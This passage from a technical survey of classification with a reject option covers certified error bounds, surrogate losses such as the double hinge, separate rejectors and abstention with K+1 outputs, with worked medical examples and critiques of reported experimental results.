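That figure holds only if the hospital chose the threshold before looking at the cases. If it tries many thresholds and keeps the best, it may pick one that looked good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm sorts the cases by confidence and tries the threshold in the middle. If the bound there is below the cap, it next tries a lower threshold, which covers more inputs; otherwise it tries a higher one. With 2,000 cases this takes 11 steps. The algorithm allows each step a failure probability of δ/11, so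 the chance that any of the 11 bounds fails is at most δ. This raises the hospital's bound to 2.1%. With ten times as many cases and the same observed error rate, it would be about 1.3%.

The certificate is valid even if the network or its confidence scores are poor. If the scores rank inputs badly, the search ends with low coverage or a bound above the cap. The certificate does require future inputs to come from the same population as the labelled cases. It also bounds only the average error rate across answered inputs, so one group of patients can have a much higher error rate than another.

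Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on three collections of labelled photographs, with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they capped the error rate at 1%. The network classified 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On the much larger ImageNet, they counted a classification as correct if the true class was among the network's top five predictions. With a cap of 2%, their better network classified 59% of the test images and got 1.9% of those wrong. In every setting they report, the error rate on test images was below the cap.

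The reported bounds are nevertheless too low. On CIFAR-10, the classifier made about 31 errors in 3,911 answers on the images used to choose the threshold. The binomial formula gives a bound of about 1.5% for these counts, but the reported bound is 0.99%. For the ImageNet result, the formula gives about 2.3%, and the reported bound is 2.0%. The experiments show that the search finds useful thresholds, but the error counts do not support a 99.9% guarantee at the stated caps.

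*Learn then Test* (2021) uses the same binomial tail to calculate a p-value for each threshold. A small p-value means that so few errors would be unlikely if the selective risk exceeded the cap. The paper applies the method to ImageNet with a cap of 15% and δ = 0.1, over 100 random splits of the data.

### Never being wrong

If a classifier gives 1,000 answers without an error, we can certify only that its selective risk is below 0.3%, at δ = 0.05 and for a threshold fixed in advance. No finite test can establish that a classifier never errs, so that guarantee requires an assumption about the problem. El-Yaniv and Wiener assume a noise-free problem, in which some classifier in a known family is always right.

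For example, suppose every patient whose marker is above some unknown level is ill and every other patient is healthy. In the training data, the highest reading from a healthy patient is 43 and the lowest from an ill patient is 47. Any cut-off between 43 and 47 fits the data, and all of these cut-offs agree about every reading outside that range. A classifier that answers only where they agree never makes a mistake, because the true cut-off is one of them. If readings are evenly spread, a classifier trained on 100 cases this way abstains on about 2% of patients.

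The same strategy works for any family of classifiers, but coverage may be very low. If the family contains every possible labelling of the inputs, the classifiers that fit the training data disagree on every new input, so the selective classifier never answers. The guarantee also disappears when there is noise. In the original blood test, for example, the classes overlap, so one patient with an unusual reading could rule out the best cut-off.

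In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener extended the idea to noisy problems by changing the goal. Whenever their classifier answers, it gives the same answer as the best classifier in the family, even if that answer is wrong. Under a condition on the noise, the share of inputs on which it abstains shrinks towards zero as the training data grow. The strategy requires finding the classifier with the fewest training errors, which is computationally hard when there is noise.

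### Separate limits for each class

A classifier can meet a cap on the overall selective risk and still fail on a rare class. If 2% of patients are ill, a classifier that calls everyone healthy has a selective risk of 2% but misses every ill patient. *Classification with confidence* (Lei, 2014) therefore sets a separate limit for each class. Each class gets a region of inputs that must contain a set share of that class, and the classifier abstains where the two regions overlap. Lei found the regions with the smallest overlap by extending the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on the best test for a fixed rate of false alarms.

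In the blood test, suppose the classifier may misdiagnose at most 5% of healthy patients and 5% of ill ones. The healthy region must then extend up to a reading of 46.4 and the ill region down to 43.6. The classifier abstains where the two regions overlap, which is on 3.8% of patients. With limits of 1%, the overlap runs from 36.7 to 53.3, and the classifier abstains on 24%. With limits of 10%, the regions don't meet, and readings between 42.8 and 47.2 belong to neither.

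*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) extends this approach to K classes. The classifier has a separate threshold for each class and lists every class whose posterior reaches its threshold. A doctor then learns more than from a plain abstention, because the list shows which diagnoses remain possible. The list can be empty when the error limits are loose. *Learning Confidence Sets using Support Vector Machines* (2018) fits the regions for two classes without first estimating the posterior.

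In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) asked how much data this takes for two classes. Their method chooses both regions from a fixed family with VC dimension d, the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. With n training examples, its abstention rate exceeds that of the best pair of regions in the family by at most order √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor. They proved that no method can improve on order √(d/n) for every problem, so halving the excess takes about four times as much data. The proof uses many pairs of inputs, in which one input is slightly more typical of the first class and the other of the second. With too few examples, the learner can't tell which is which, and wrong guesses force the regions to overlap.

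Their method lets the class errors exceed the limits by a small slack, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a test has two possible results, low and high, and exactly 95% of healthy patients have a low result and 95% of ill patients have a high one. Calling low results healthy and high results ill misdiagnoses 5% of each class, with no abstentions. If the errors have to be strictly below 5%, each class's region must include both results, so the classifier abstains on everyone. A learner with a finite sample can't distinguish an error of 5% from one of 5.1%, so it would need a safety margin to stay within the limits, and any margin can have the same effect.

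Random choice can keep the average error within the limit despite the slack. With a limit of 5% and a slack of one percentage point, the learner keeps each region with probability 5/6 and otherwise replaces it with the whole range of inputs, which excludes no inputs. The average error is then at most 5/6 × 6% = 5%. The replacements can cause abstention on at most another third of all inputs, or at most another 4% if the slack is 0.1 points. Kalan and colleagues make the random choice once for the whole classifier, so a hospital could still get a classifier with a 6% error. Making a new random choice for each patient would avoid this.

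Neural networks were compared with Lei's method on six datasets, with the error rate of each class limited to 5%. The table shows averages over ten runs for one version of the network, trained with a loss that is large mainly where both regions include an input. Each class's error rate is in brackets.

| Dataset | Lei's method abstains | Network of Kalan and colleagues abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal disorders | 35.1% (3.3%, 5.2%) | 25.9% (4.7%, 5.4%) |
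| Telescope events | 59.7% (5.0%, 4.9%) | 43.3% (4.2%, 4.9%) |
| Brain signals, one person | 22.9% (3.5%, 2.5%) | 0.7% (6.6%, 4.0%) |
| Vowel sounds | 56.1% (5.3%, 5.4%) | 44.8% (5.5%, 4.8%) |
| Electric motor faults | 28.3% (5.4%, 5.1%) | 1.7% (4.4%, 5.4%) |
| Simulated data | 60.4% (4.9%, 5.1%) | 40.9% (6.1%, 5.2%) |

The network abstains less on every dataset, but on the brain signals and the simulated data it does so partly by exceeding an error limit. The telescope result is more convincing, because both errors are within the limits and the test set has 5,706 events. On the simulated data, another version of the network kept both errors below 5% and still abstained on only 50.6% of inputs. The brain-signal comparison is also weak because the abstention rate of Lei's method had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. A few runs in which it abstained on almost everything probably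 account for most of its average.

The source of the advantage is less clear. Kalan and colleagues implemented Lei's method by thresholding nonparametric estimates of the posterior, but trained a neural network for their own method. They did not test Lei's thresholds on posteriors from a similar network, so the gain may come as much from the better model as from learning the two regions directly.

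## How is abstention learned with two classes?

Chow's rule requires the true posteriors, but a learner has only labelled examples. It can estimate the posteriors and apply the rule to the estimates. It can also train a score with a loss that includes the abstention cost c, or train a classifier and a rejector as separate functions. Call the classes −1 and +1, let p be the posterior of class +1 at an input, and take c below 1/2, because a higher cost makes abstaining pointless with two classes. Chow's rule then predicts −1 if p is below c, predicts +1 if p is above 1 − c, and abstains in between.

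### Plug-in rules

A plug-in rule is Chow's rule with an estimate of p in place of the true value. One example is logistic regression that abstains when its larger probability is below 1 − c. Herbei and Wegkamp (2006) worked out how far the risk of such a rule can exceed the minimum. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) explain in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss* that this bound depends on how accurate the estimates are and how often p is near c or 1 − c.

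The estimate of p needs to be accurate only near those two values, because an error elsewhere doesn't change the decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which c is 0.2. If p exceeds 0.8, the right output is +1, and knowing whether p also exceeds 0.88 or 0.96 doesn't change it. Near a threshold, the decision is easy to get wrong, but a wrong decision adds little to the risk. If the true p is 0.81 and the estimate is 0.79, the rule abstains and incurs a loss of 0.20, when answering would have had an expected loss of 0.19.

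If every estimate is within ε of the true p, and ε is less than 1 − 2c, no estimate is on the wrong side of both thresholds. The rule can then make a wrong decision only where p is within ε of c or 1 − c, and each wrong decision adds at most ε to the risk. The excess risk (the risk minus the lowest possible risk) is therefore at most ε times the share of inputs where p is that close to a threshold.

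The margin condition limits that share. It requires that, for some constants A and κ and every t > 0,

P(|p − c| ≤ t) ≤ A t^κ and P(|p − (1 − c)| ≤ t) ≤ A t^κ

The excess risk of the plug-in rule is then at most 2A ε^(1+κ). With κ = 0, every distribution satisfies the condition. In the example with evenly spread posteriors, each band contains at most a fraction 2t of the inputs, so κ = 1, and halving ε divides the bound by four. If p never comes within a certain distance of either threshold, the condition holds for every κ, and the plug-in rule is optimal once ε is below that distance. At c = 1/2 the two thresholds coincide, and the condition becomes the one Tsybakov (2004) used for ordinary classification.

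Moderate errors in the estimates can therefore do little harm. With evenly spread posteriors and c = 0.2, estimates that are always 0.05 less confident than they should be raise the risk only from 0.16 to 0.1625.

The weakness of plug-in rules is that most methods try to fit the posterior everywhere. Logistic regression fits a curve of fixed shape, which may fit well where p is near 0.99 but misplace the point where p crosses 0.8. An alternative is to search directly for the classifier with the lowest average loss on the training data. Herbei and Wegkamp gave guarantees for that too, but the loss changes in jumps. Yuan and Wegkamp (2010) note in *Classification Methods with Reject Option Based on Convex Risk Minimization* that minimising it is typically NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

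### The double hinge loss

Bartlett and Wegkamp replaced the jumps with a convex loss. They started from the support vector machine, which learns a score f(x) and predicts the class from its sign. Let y be the true class and z = y f(x), so that z is positive when the prediction is right. The machine minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z). To allow abstention, Bartlett and Wegkamp let the classifier answer only if |f(x)| exceeds a threshold τ, and they made the loss steeper for scores with the wrong sign:

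- φ(z) = 1 − az if z < 0
- φ(z) = 1 − z if 0 ≤ z < 1
- φ(z) = 0 if z ≥ 1

The slope is a = (1 − c)/c. It is 4 when c = 0.2 and 1 when c = 1/2, which makes the loss the ordinary hinge.

At c = 0.2 and p = 0.6, a score of +1 has a loss of 0 if the class is +1 and 1 + 4 = 5 if it is −1, so its expected loss is 0.4 × 5 = 2. A score of 0 has a loss of 1 for either class. The table compares three scores under both losses.

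| Loss | p | Score −1 | Score 0 | Score +1 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double hinge | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Double hinge | 0.9 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Ordinary hinge | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | +1 |
| Ordinary hinge | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | +1 |

The expected loss is linear between the scores −1, 0 and +1 and doesn't fall any further beyond −1 or +1, so checking these three scores is enough. With the double hinge, the classifier abstains at p = 0.6 and answers at p = 0.9, as Chow's rule does. The two agree for every p because the expected losses at −1, 0 and +1 are p/c, 1 and (1 − p)/c. Multiplied by c, these are the expected costs of predicting −1, abstaining and predicting +1.

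With the ordinary hinge, the best score is +1 at both p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, so no threshold can make the classifier abstain on the first input and answer the second. Wegkamp and Yuan (2012) generalise the hinge for this reason. With limited data, the scores of an ordinary support vector machine do vary, so a threshold may still remove some errors. But as the data and the family of scores grow, the scores approach −1 and +1 and no longer indicate confidence.

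For thresholds up to 1 − c, the ordinary hinge and the double hinge are both upper bounds on the true cost. The ordinary hinge is closer to that cost because it is never higher than the double hinge. However, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) report in *Learning with Rejection* that the double hinge did better in experiments than alternatives with tighter bounds.

Training with the double hinge is not much harder than training an ordinary support vector machine, because

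φ(z) = max(0, 1 − z) + ((1 − 2c)/c) × max(0, −z)

The second term is an extra penalty on scores with the wrong sign. Bartlett and Wegkamp's classifier computes a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and the training inputs, and standard convex optimization software can find the weights. Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2009), in *Support vector machines with a reject option*, derived a double hinge by requiring the classifier to be consistent and also sparse, meaning that only some of the training examples have nonzero weight. Their loss focuses the estimation of p on the regions near the two thresholds, the only places where a plug-in rule needs an accurate estimate.

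In practice, training only comes close to the minimum of the surrogate. With τ = 1/2, Bartlett and Wegkamp proved that

excess risk ≤ 2c × excess double-hinge risk

If c = 0.2 and the double-hinge risk is within 0.05 of its minimum, the true risk is within 0.02 of its minimum. The constant relating these two gaps, 0.4, can't be any smaller. At p = 0.6, a score just above 1/2 has an expected double-hinge loss of 1.5, which is 0.5 above the minimum. The classifier then answers with an expected loss of 0.4 instead of abstaining with a loss of 0.2, and the difference of 0.2 is exactly 0.4 × 0.5. Yuan and Wegkamp showed that any threshold τ between 0 and 1 works, but the constant becomes c/min(τ, 1 − τ), which rises to 2 at τ = 0.1.

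### Smooth losses

Yuan and Wegkamp also worked out which other convex losses lead to Chow's rule. For a smooth loss φ, the best score f at an input minimises pφ(f) + (1 − p)φ(−f). Setting the derivative to zero gives

1 − p = φ′(f) / (φ′(f) + φ′(−f))

The classifier should start predicting +1 where 1 − p = c, so τ must be the score at which the right-hand side equals c. Yuan and Wegkamp proved that a convex loss φ works with a threshold τ if and only if τ meets this condition, φ is differentiable at both τ and −τ, and φ′(τ) is negative.

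| Loss | φ(z) | Threshold τ | At c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (1 − z)² | 1 − 2c | 0.6 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − z)² | 1 − 2c | 0.6 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−z)) | ln((1 − c)/c) | 1.39 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | ½ ln((1 − c)/c) | 0.69 |
| Double hinge | as above | any between 0 and 1 | any between 0 and 1 |
| Ordinary hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | none | none |

The logistic loss is the cross-entropy for two classes. A logistic score of 1.39 corresponds to p = 0.8, so using this threshold is a plug-in rule in different units. The other smooth losses in the table also give plug-in rules, because the best score determines p. If the penalty c for abstaining changes, only the threshold has to move. The best double-hinge score determines only which of the three decisions is right for one value of c, so a new value requires new training.

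The double hinge has a stronger bound than the squared loss. For the squared loss, the excess risk is at most the square root of the excess squared-loss risk. If training ends with a squared-loss risk 0.01 above the minimum, the excess risk is at most 0.1. Under the margin condition, the exponent in this bound improves from 1/2 to (1 + κ)/(2 + κ), which is 2/3 for κ = 1.

### How much data does it take?

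The square root costs less than it seems to, because smooth losses approach their own minimum faster. Suppose the family of scores has a fixed number of parameters and contains the ideal score for the loss in use. The excess risk of a smooth surrogate then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, while the double hinge needs a margin condition to come close to that. Once the bounds convert surrogate risk into true risk, both guarantees shrink at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors:

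n^(−(1+κ)/(2+κ))

With κ = 0 the rate is n^(−1/2), so cutting the excess risk tenfold takes 100 times as much data. With κ = 1 it takes about 32 times as much. As κ grows, the rate approaches 1/n, and the data needed falls toward ten times as much. Rates better than n^(−1/2) are called fast rates.

The margin condition helps because it makes comparisons between scores less noisy. When few inputs are near the thresholds, a score with almost the lowest risk must be close to the ideal score on most inputs. The difference between their losses then varies little from one example to the next, so a smaller sample is enough to measure it. If the family doesn't contain a good score, Bartlett and Wegkamp's bound stays large because it includes an extra term that more data doesn't reduce, equal to twice the excess surrogate risk of the best score in the family.

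Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, obtained a fast rate without the margin condition and without assuming that the family contains the best classifier. Their algorithm uses half of the data to find the classifier with the fewest errors and all the others that do almost as well. It pairs each of these with the first to form a classifier that answers where the two agree and abstains where they disagree. It then chooses the pair with the lowest risk on the other half of the data.

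In ordinary classification, choosing between two almost equally good classifiers can take a great deal of data. An abstaining learner doesn't have to choose. Wherever the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, so their error rates there average 1/2. Abstaining costs only c, so the pair has a lower risk than the average of its members, by 1/2 − c times the share of inputs on which they disagree. For a family with VC dimension d, the excess risk is at most of order

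d log(n/d) / (n(1/2 − c))

This is a fast rate even at c = 0.49, where abstaining has only a slightly lower expected loss than random guessing, but the factor 1/(1/2 − c) is then 100. Ignoring constants, the bound improves on the usual √(d/n) only when there are more than about two million examples per unit of VC dimension. At c = 0.2, about 400 per unit are enough.

Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy measure excess risk against the best classifier in a family of classifiers that always answer, while Bartlett and Wegkamp measure it against Chow's rule. With evenly spread posteriors and c = 0.2, a classifier that always answers has a risk of at least 0.25. A learner could match that risk and still be far above the 0.16 of Chow's rule.

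### A separate rejector

All these methods use one score both to predict the class and to decide whether to answer. Cortes and colleagues use a classifier h and a rejector r from two different families, and train them on the joint loss

L(h, r, x, y) = 1[y h(x) ≤ 0] × 1[r(x) > 0] + c × 1[r(x) ≤ 0]

Here 1[·] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This is the two-class form of the loss that Mao and colleagues later used for K classes.

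Cortes and colleagues justify the second function with a sketch of inputs on a line, to which we add numbers here. Suppose patients' readings are evenly spread between 0 and 10. Patients below 4 are equally likely to be healthy (−1) or ill (+1), those between 4 and 6 are all healthy, and those above 6 are all ill. If h and r must both be linear and c = 0.2, the best pair is h(x) = x − 6 and r(x) = x − 4. This pair abstains on the 40% of patients below 4 and never errs on the rest, so its risk is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, the lowest possible.

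If the classifier uses only the score x − 6 and abstains when |x − 6| ≤ τ, raising τ from 0 makes it abstain first on patients with readings near 6, whom it would otherwise diagnose correctly. Patients with readings near 0, whose diagnoses are correct only half the time, have scores among the largest in absolute value. No τ brings the risk below 0.20, the risk of answering every time. With the score x − 3 and τ = 3, the classifier abstains on everyone with a reading below 6 and calls everyone else ill, which lowers the risk to 0.12. No linear score with a single threshold on its absolute value has a lower risk.

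The joint loss also changes in jumps, so Cortes and colleagues train on a convex upper bound:

max(1 + (r(x) − y h(x))/2, c(1 − r(x)/(1 − 2c)), 0)

At c = 0.2 and p = 0.6, the surrogate risk is smallest at h = 0 and r = −0.96, so the classifier abstains. At the same c and p = 0.9, it is smallest at h = 2.6 and r = 0.6, so the classifier predicts +1. The excess risk is at most 1/((1 − c)(1 − 2c)) times the excess surrogate risk. This factor is about 2.1 at c = 0.2 and about 18 at c = 0.45.

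This guarantee compares the pair with the best of all possible functions, but if every function were available, a threshold on p would be just as good. A separate rejector can therefore have an advantage only when the families of functions are restricted. Cortes and colleagues have another guarantee for restricted families, but it requires that some pair in them never abstains and never errs. No such pair exists in the example where diagnoses below 4 are coin tosses. These guarantees therefore do not show that the surrogate finds the best pair in restricted families. A second function also takes more data to learn. Cortes and colleagues' bound on the gap between training risk and true risk includes a separate term for the richness of the rejector's family.

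Cortes and colleagues compared this method with the double hinge on seven public datasets. The table shows the average abstention-cost risk on test data over five random splits at c = 0.25, with the share of abstentions in brackets.

| Dataset | Double hinge | Separate rejector |
|---|---|---|
| cod | 0.176 (19%) | 0.098 (2%) |
| skin | 0.158 (9%) | 0.043 (5%) |
| banknote | 0.061 (7%) | 0.030 (4%) |
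| haberman | 0.261 (88%) | 0.211 (44%) |
| pima | 0.241 (6%) | 0.171 (70%) |
| australian | 0.115 (14%) | 0.111 (17%) |
| liver | 0.236 (40%) | 0.248 (98%) |

The separate rejector has the lower risk on six datasets, and the difference is statistically significant on five. The risk of 0.171 reported for pima, the diabetes data that Tortorella used, must be a mistake or come from different runs, because abstaining on 70% of patients alone contributes 0.175. Adding the reported errors brings the risk to about 0.218, which is still lower than the double hinge's.

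A classifier that always abstained would have a risk of 0.25. The double hinge does worse than that on haberman, so it is a weak baseline there. The separate rejector was also tuned over 121 combinations of two regularisation strengths, compared with 12 thresholds for the double hinge. The large gains on cod and skin are hard to dismiss, but the experiment doesn't include the natural competitor, a plug-in rule. *Boosting with Abstention* (2016), by the same three researchers, proposes a boosting method that adds a simple classifier and a simple rejector to an ensemble in each round.

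### Which threshold?

The argument against thresholds is consistent with the proof by Franc and colleagues that thresholding the conditional risk is optimal for any fixed classifier, because Cortes and colleagues object to thresholding a different quantity, the size of the score. For the classifier x − 6, the conditional risk is 1/2 below a reading of 4 and zero above, so a threshold of 0.2 on that risk makes the classifier abstain on exactly the right patients. The size of the score, |x − 6|, can rank patients in the wrong order. It is 5 for a patient with a reading of 1 and only 1 for a patient with a reading of 7, so the first patient looks safer even though their conditional risk is 1/2 and the second patient's is zero.

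*Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) repeats the exception that Cortes and colleagues make for the Bayes classifier. That exception has to apply to the score, not just to the predicted classes. In the example, the classifier x − 6 already predicts as well as the Bayes classifier, because no classifier beats a coin toss below 4, but its score is useless for deciding when to abstain. The ideal score for the ordinary hinge loss is also useless for this. Cortes and colleagues give the Bayes solution the score p − 1/2, whose size ranks inputs by conditional risk.

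Recalibration can sometimes repair a bad score. In the example, the signed score x − 6 still determines the reading, so a flexible enough fit of p to that score would lower the risk to 0.08. Recalibration would not work on the disc that Mao and colleagues used as a counterexample to linear scores with an abstain label. Unless the disc's two lines are parallel, points with the same score can lie on opposite sides of the line that bounds the region of random labels, and only a function of the input itself can distinguish them.

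Franc and colleagues learn such a function for an existing classifier. In one of their two methods, they record the classifier's loss on each labelled example and fit a regression that predicts this loss from the input. With enough data and a flexible enough regression, the prediction approaches the conditional risk. Subtracting it from c gives a rejector r(x) like that of Cortes and colleagues, so in practice the two sides recommend much the same thing. The classifier should not have trained on these examples, because a classifier that has memorised its training data makes hardly any errors on it.

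Training both functions together can still give a better classifier. Suppose 78% of the patients with readings below 4 are ill, and nothing else changes. The linear classifier with the fewest errors now labels everyone ill and is wrong on 28.8% of patients, compared with 31.2% for a cut-off at 6. Even if its conditional risk is known exactly, the best rejector for this classifier abstains on everyone below 6, for a risk of 0.12. The pair with a cut-off at 6 and abstention below 4 still has a risk of 0.08. The classifier trained on its own misdiagnoses every healthy patient between 4 and 6 because this reduces errors on patients below 4, but the rejector then abstains on those patients anyway.

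## How is a classifier with K+1 outputs trained?

A neural network that sorts inputs into K classes can have one extra output for abstaining instead of a separate rejector. No training example has the label K+1, so ordinary cross-entropy would teach the network never to abstain, and training requires a different loss.

### Giving every example a second label

The solution starts from the loss itself. If h(x) is the label with the highest score, the abstention loss is

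1[h(x) ≠ y] × 1[h(x) ≠ K+1] + c × 1[h(x) = K+1]

The label K+1 never matches the true label, so 1[h(x) ≠ y] equals 1 whenever the classifier abstains. The loss is therefore the same as

1[h(x) ≠ y] − (1 − c) × 1[h(x) = K+1]

Replacing 1[h(x) = K+1] with 1 − 1[h(x) ≠ K+1] gives

1[h(x) ≠ y] + (1 − c) × 1[h(x) ≠ K+1] − (1 − c)

At c = 0.3, the loss is 0 + 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 for a right answer, 1 + 0.7 − 0.7 = 1 for a wrong answer, and 1 + 0 − 0.7 = 0.3 for an abstention, as intended.

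The last term is a constant, so it doesn't affect training. The other two are ordinary classification errors. One counts a mistake if the correct label is y, and the other counts a mistake if the correct label is K+1. Putting a surrogate loss ℓ in place of each gives

ℓ(h, x, y) + (1 − c) ℓ(h, x, K+1)

In effect, every training example appears twice, once with its own label and a weight of 1, and once with the label K+1 and a weight of 1 − c. A smaller penalty c for abstaining gives the extra label more weight.

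This derivation comes from Mao and colleagues, but the loss is older. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, obtained it from a more general loss that weights each output by how much smaller its penalty is than the worst output's. A right answer has weight 1, an abstention has weight 1 − c, and a wrong answer has weight 0.

### What the extra output learns

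With cross-entropy as ℓ, the expected loss at an input is

−Σ p(y|x) ln s_y − (1 − c) ln s_{K+1}, summed over the K classes y,

where s_y is the softmax value of label y. The weights p(y|x) and 1 − c add up to 2 − c. A weighted sum of this kind is smallest when the softmax values are proportional to the weights, so the best values are

s_y = p(y|x)/(2 − c) for each class, and s_{K+1} = (1 − c)/(2 − c)

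The last output is the largest when 1 − c exceeds every posterior, which is when Chow's rule abstains. With posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the four outputs at c = 0.3 are 0.353, 0.176, 0.059 and 0.412, so the classifier abstains. At c = 0.5 they are 0.400, 0.200, 0.067 and 0.333, so it predicts class 1.

The ideal value of the extra output depends only on c. At c = 0.3 it is 0.412 for both a clear photograph and a blurred one, and only the class outputs differ. Dividing the class outputs by their sum gives the posteriors. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this loss therefore leads to the same classifier as a plug-in rule, and one could change c afterwards without retraining. In a real network the extra output varies from input to input because the fit is imperfect.

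The construction also works with other losses. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Consistent Multi-Class Classification with Rejection to be Compatible with Arbitrary Losses*, proved that abstention with K classes is equivalent to ordinary classification with K+1 classes. In the equivalent problem, an input has class y with probability p(y|x)/(2 − c) and class K+1 with probability (1 − c)/(2 − c). For any classifier,

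excess abstention-cost risk = (2 − c) × excess error rate in the (K+1)-class problem

In the example with c = 0.3, predicting class 1 is wrong with probability 0.647 in the (K+1)-class problem, and predicting K+1 is wrong with probability 0.588. Multiplying the difference by 1.7 gives 0.1, which is how much the risk of predicting class 1 exceeds the risk of abstaining in the original problem. Any loss that is consistent for ordinary classification is therefore also consistent for classification with a reject option.

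The loss affects what the outputs mean. The table shows the ideal outputs for the same posteriors and c = 0.3, where s is the softmax value of the label in question.

| Loss ℓ | Formula | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | K+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −ln s | 0.353 | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.412 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | (1 − s^0.7)/0.7 | 0.361 | 0.036 | 0.001 | 0.603 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 − s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

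Under the mean absolute error, the ideal outputs show only which decision is right, so changing c requires retraining, as with the double hinge. Cao and colleagues see an advantage in losses that don't require accurate probabilities, because deep networks often estimate them badly. They recommend the generalised cross-entropy as a compromise between cross-entropy and the mean absolute error.

### Abstaining without an extra output

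Before anyone had a consistent loss for the extra output, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that some well-known hinge losses can handle abstention with K scores. One is the Crammer–Singer loss, a version of the support vector machine for several classes. If u_y is the score of the true class, the loss is

max(0, 1 + highest other score − u_y)

With posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the scores 1, 0 and 0 have an expected loss of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and three equal scores have a loss of 1, so the best scores single out class 1. With posteriors of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the scores 1, 0 and 0 have an expected loss of 1.2, so three equal scores are better.

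Equal scores are a defect in ordinary classification because they don't show which class is most probable, but they are what a classifier needs to decide when to abstain if c = 1/2. The classifier answers if the gap between its two highest scores exceeds a threshold between 0 and 1, and abstains otherwise. The one-versus-all hinge loss, which trains a separate support vector machine for each class, has the same defect and is also useful for abstention when c = 1/2.

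Ramaswamy and colleagues also designed a loss that needs only log₂ K scores. With four classes, each class has a code of two signs: (+,+), (+,−), (−,+) or (−,−). Each score is multiplied by the matching sign in the true class's code, and the loss is max(0, 1 − m), where m is the smaller product. Scores that equal the code of class y, such as (1, −1), have a loss of 0 if y is the true class and 2 otherwise. Two zero scores have a loss of 1 for every class. The expected loss is thus again 2(1 − p(y|x)) for choosing class y and 1 for abstaining, so the best scores equal the code of a class only if its posterior is at least 1/2. The classifier abstains if any score is close to zero.

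For 1,024 classes, this loss uses 10 scores. In ordinary classification, a consistent convex surrogate needs at least K − 1 scores, or 1,023. Classification with abstention is easier because the classifier has to identify the most probable class only when that class has a probability above 1/2.

All three losses have versions for c below 1/2 that penalize confident mistakes more steeply. With two classes, these versions become the double hinge. None of the three losses works for c above 1/2. This restriction matters little in medicine, where abstaining is rarely more than half as bad as an error, but it may matter more when K is large.

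In experiments on six datasets, Ramaswamy and colleagues set the thresholds so that every classifier rejected 20% of the test inputs. On a dataset of 26 handwritten or printed letters, the one-versus-all loss gave errors on 0.1% of inputs and took 1,055 seconds to train, the loss with binary codes gave 0.6% and took 313 seconds, and the Crammer–Singer loss gave 1.4% and took 9,608 seconds. On forest cover data with seven classes, the errors were 19.3%, 20.4% and 23.6% in the same order, and the binary codes again trained more than three times as fast as the other two. One-versus-all had the fewest errors on four of the six datasets, so the binary codes save time but are usually less accurate. They also did badly with linear scores, because a single line then has to separate half of the classes from the other half.

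*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* generalises the one-versus-all approach. For c below 1/2, it looks for a posterior above 1 − c with K detectors, one for each class, and trains them with the loss

c φ(g_y) + (1 − c) Σ φ(−g_j), summed over the classes j other than y

Here g_j is the score of detector j, and φ is any loss that is consistent for two classes. A false alarm has weight 1 − c and a miss has weight c, so the ideal score of detector y is positive only if c p(y|x) > (1 − c)(1 − p(y|x)). This simplifies to p(y|x) > 1 − c. If no detector has a positive score, the classifier abstains. For example, with posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and c = 0.3, the left side of the first inequality is 0.18 for class 1 and the right side is 0.28. Even the most probable class therefore has a negative ideal score, and the classifier abstains.

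With the hinge as φ, this is half the one-versus-all loss of Ramaswamy and colleagues. The advantage of the general form is that φ need not be convex. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* reports that symmetric losses, for which φ(z) + φ(−z) is constant, can do better when some training labels are wrong. A plug-in rule couldn't use these losses, because they can't estimate the posterior.

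### Why a separate rejector is harder with more classes

The joint loss for a classifier and a rejector doesn't carry over directly from two classes to many. The natural extension is

ℓ(h, x, y) e^{r(x)} + c e^{−r(x)}

Let m be the lowest expected value of ℓ at an input x. The best rejector is then r(x) = ½ ln(c/m), so the classifier answers when m is below c. For this to match Chow's rule, m must depend only on the largest posterior. With two classes, m always does, because the largest posterior determines the other. *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* (2019) showed that with more than two classes, this requirement rules out natural choices of the loss.

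For cross-entropy, for example, the lowest expected loss is the entropy of the posteriors, −Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x). The entropy is 0.69 for posteriors of 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and 0.89 for posteriors of 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175. At c = 0.4, Chow's rule abstains on the first input, whose largest posterior is 0.55, and answers the second, whose largest is 0.65. The rejector ranks the two inputs in the opposite order, so no threshold makes it abstain on the first and answer the second.

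Mao and colleagues proved that a loss violating this requirement cannot have a useful guarantee, and found three that satisfy it. The simplest is the mean absolute error. Its lowest expected value is 1 minus the largest posterior probability, so the joint loss leads to Chow's rule for any number of classes. This settled a question open since 2019. However, the mean absolute error is difficult to minimise with deep networks.

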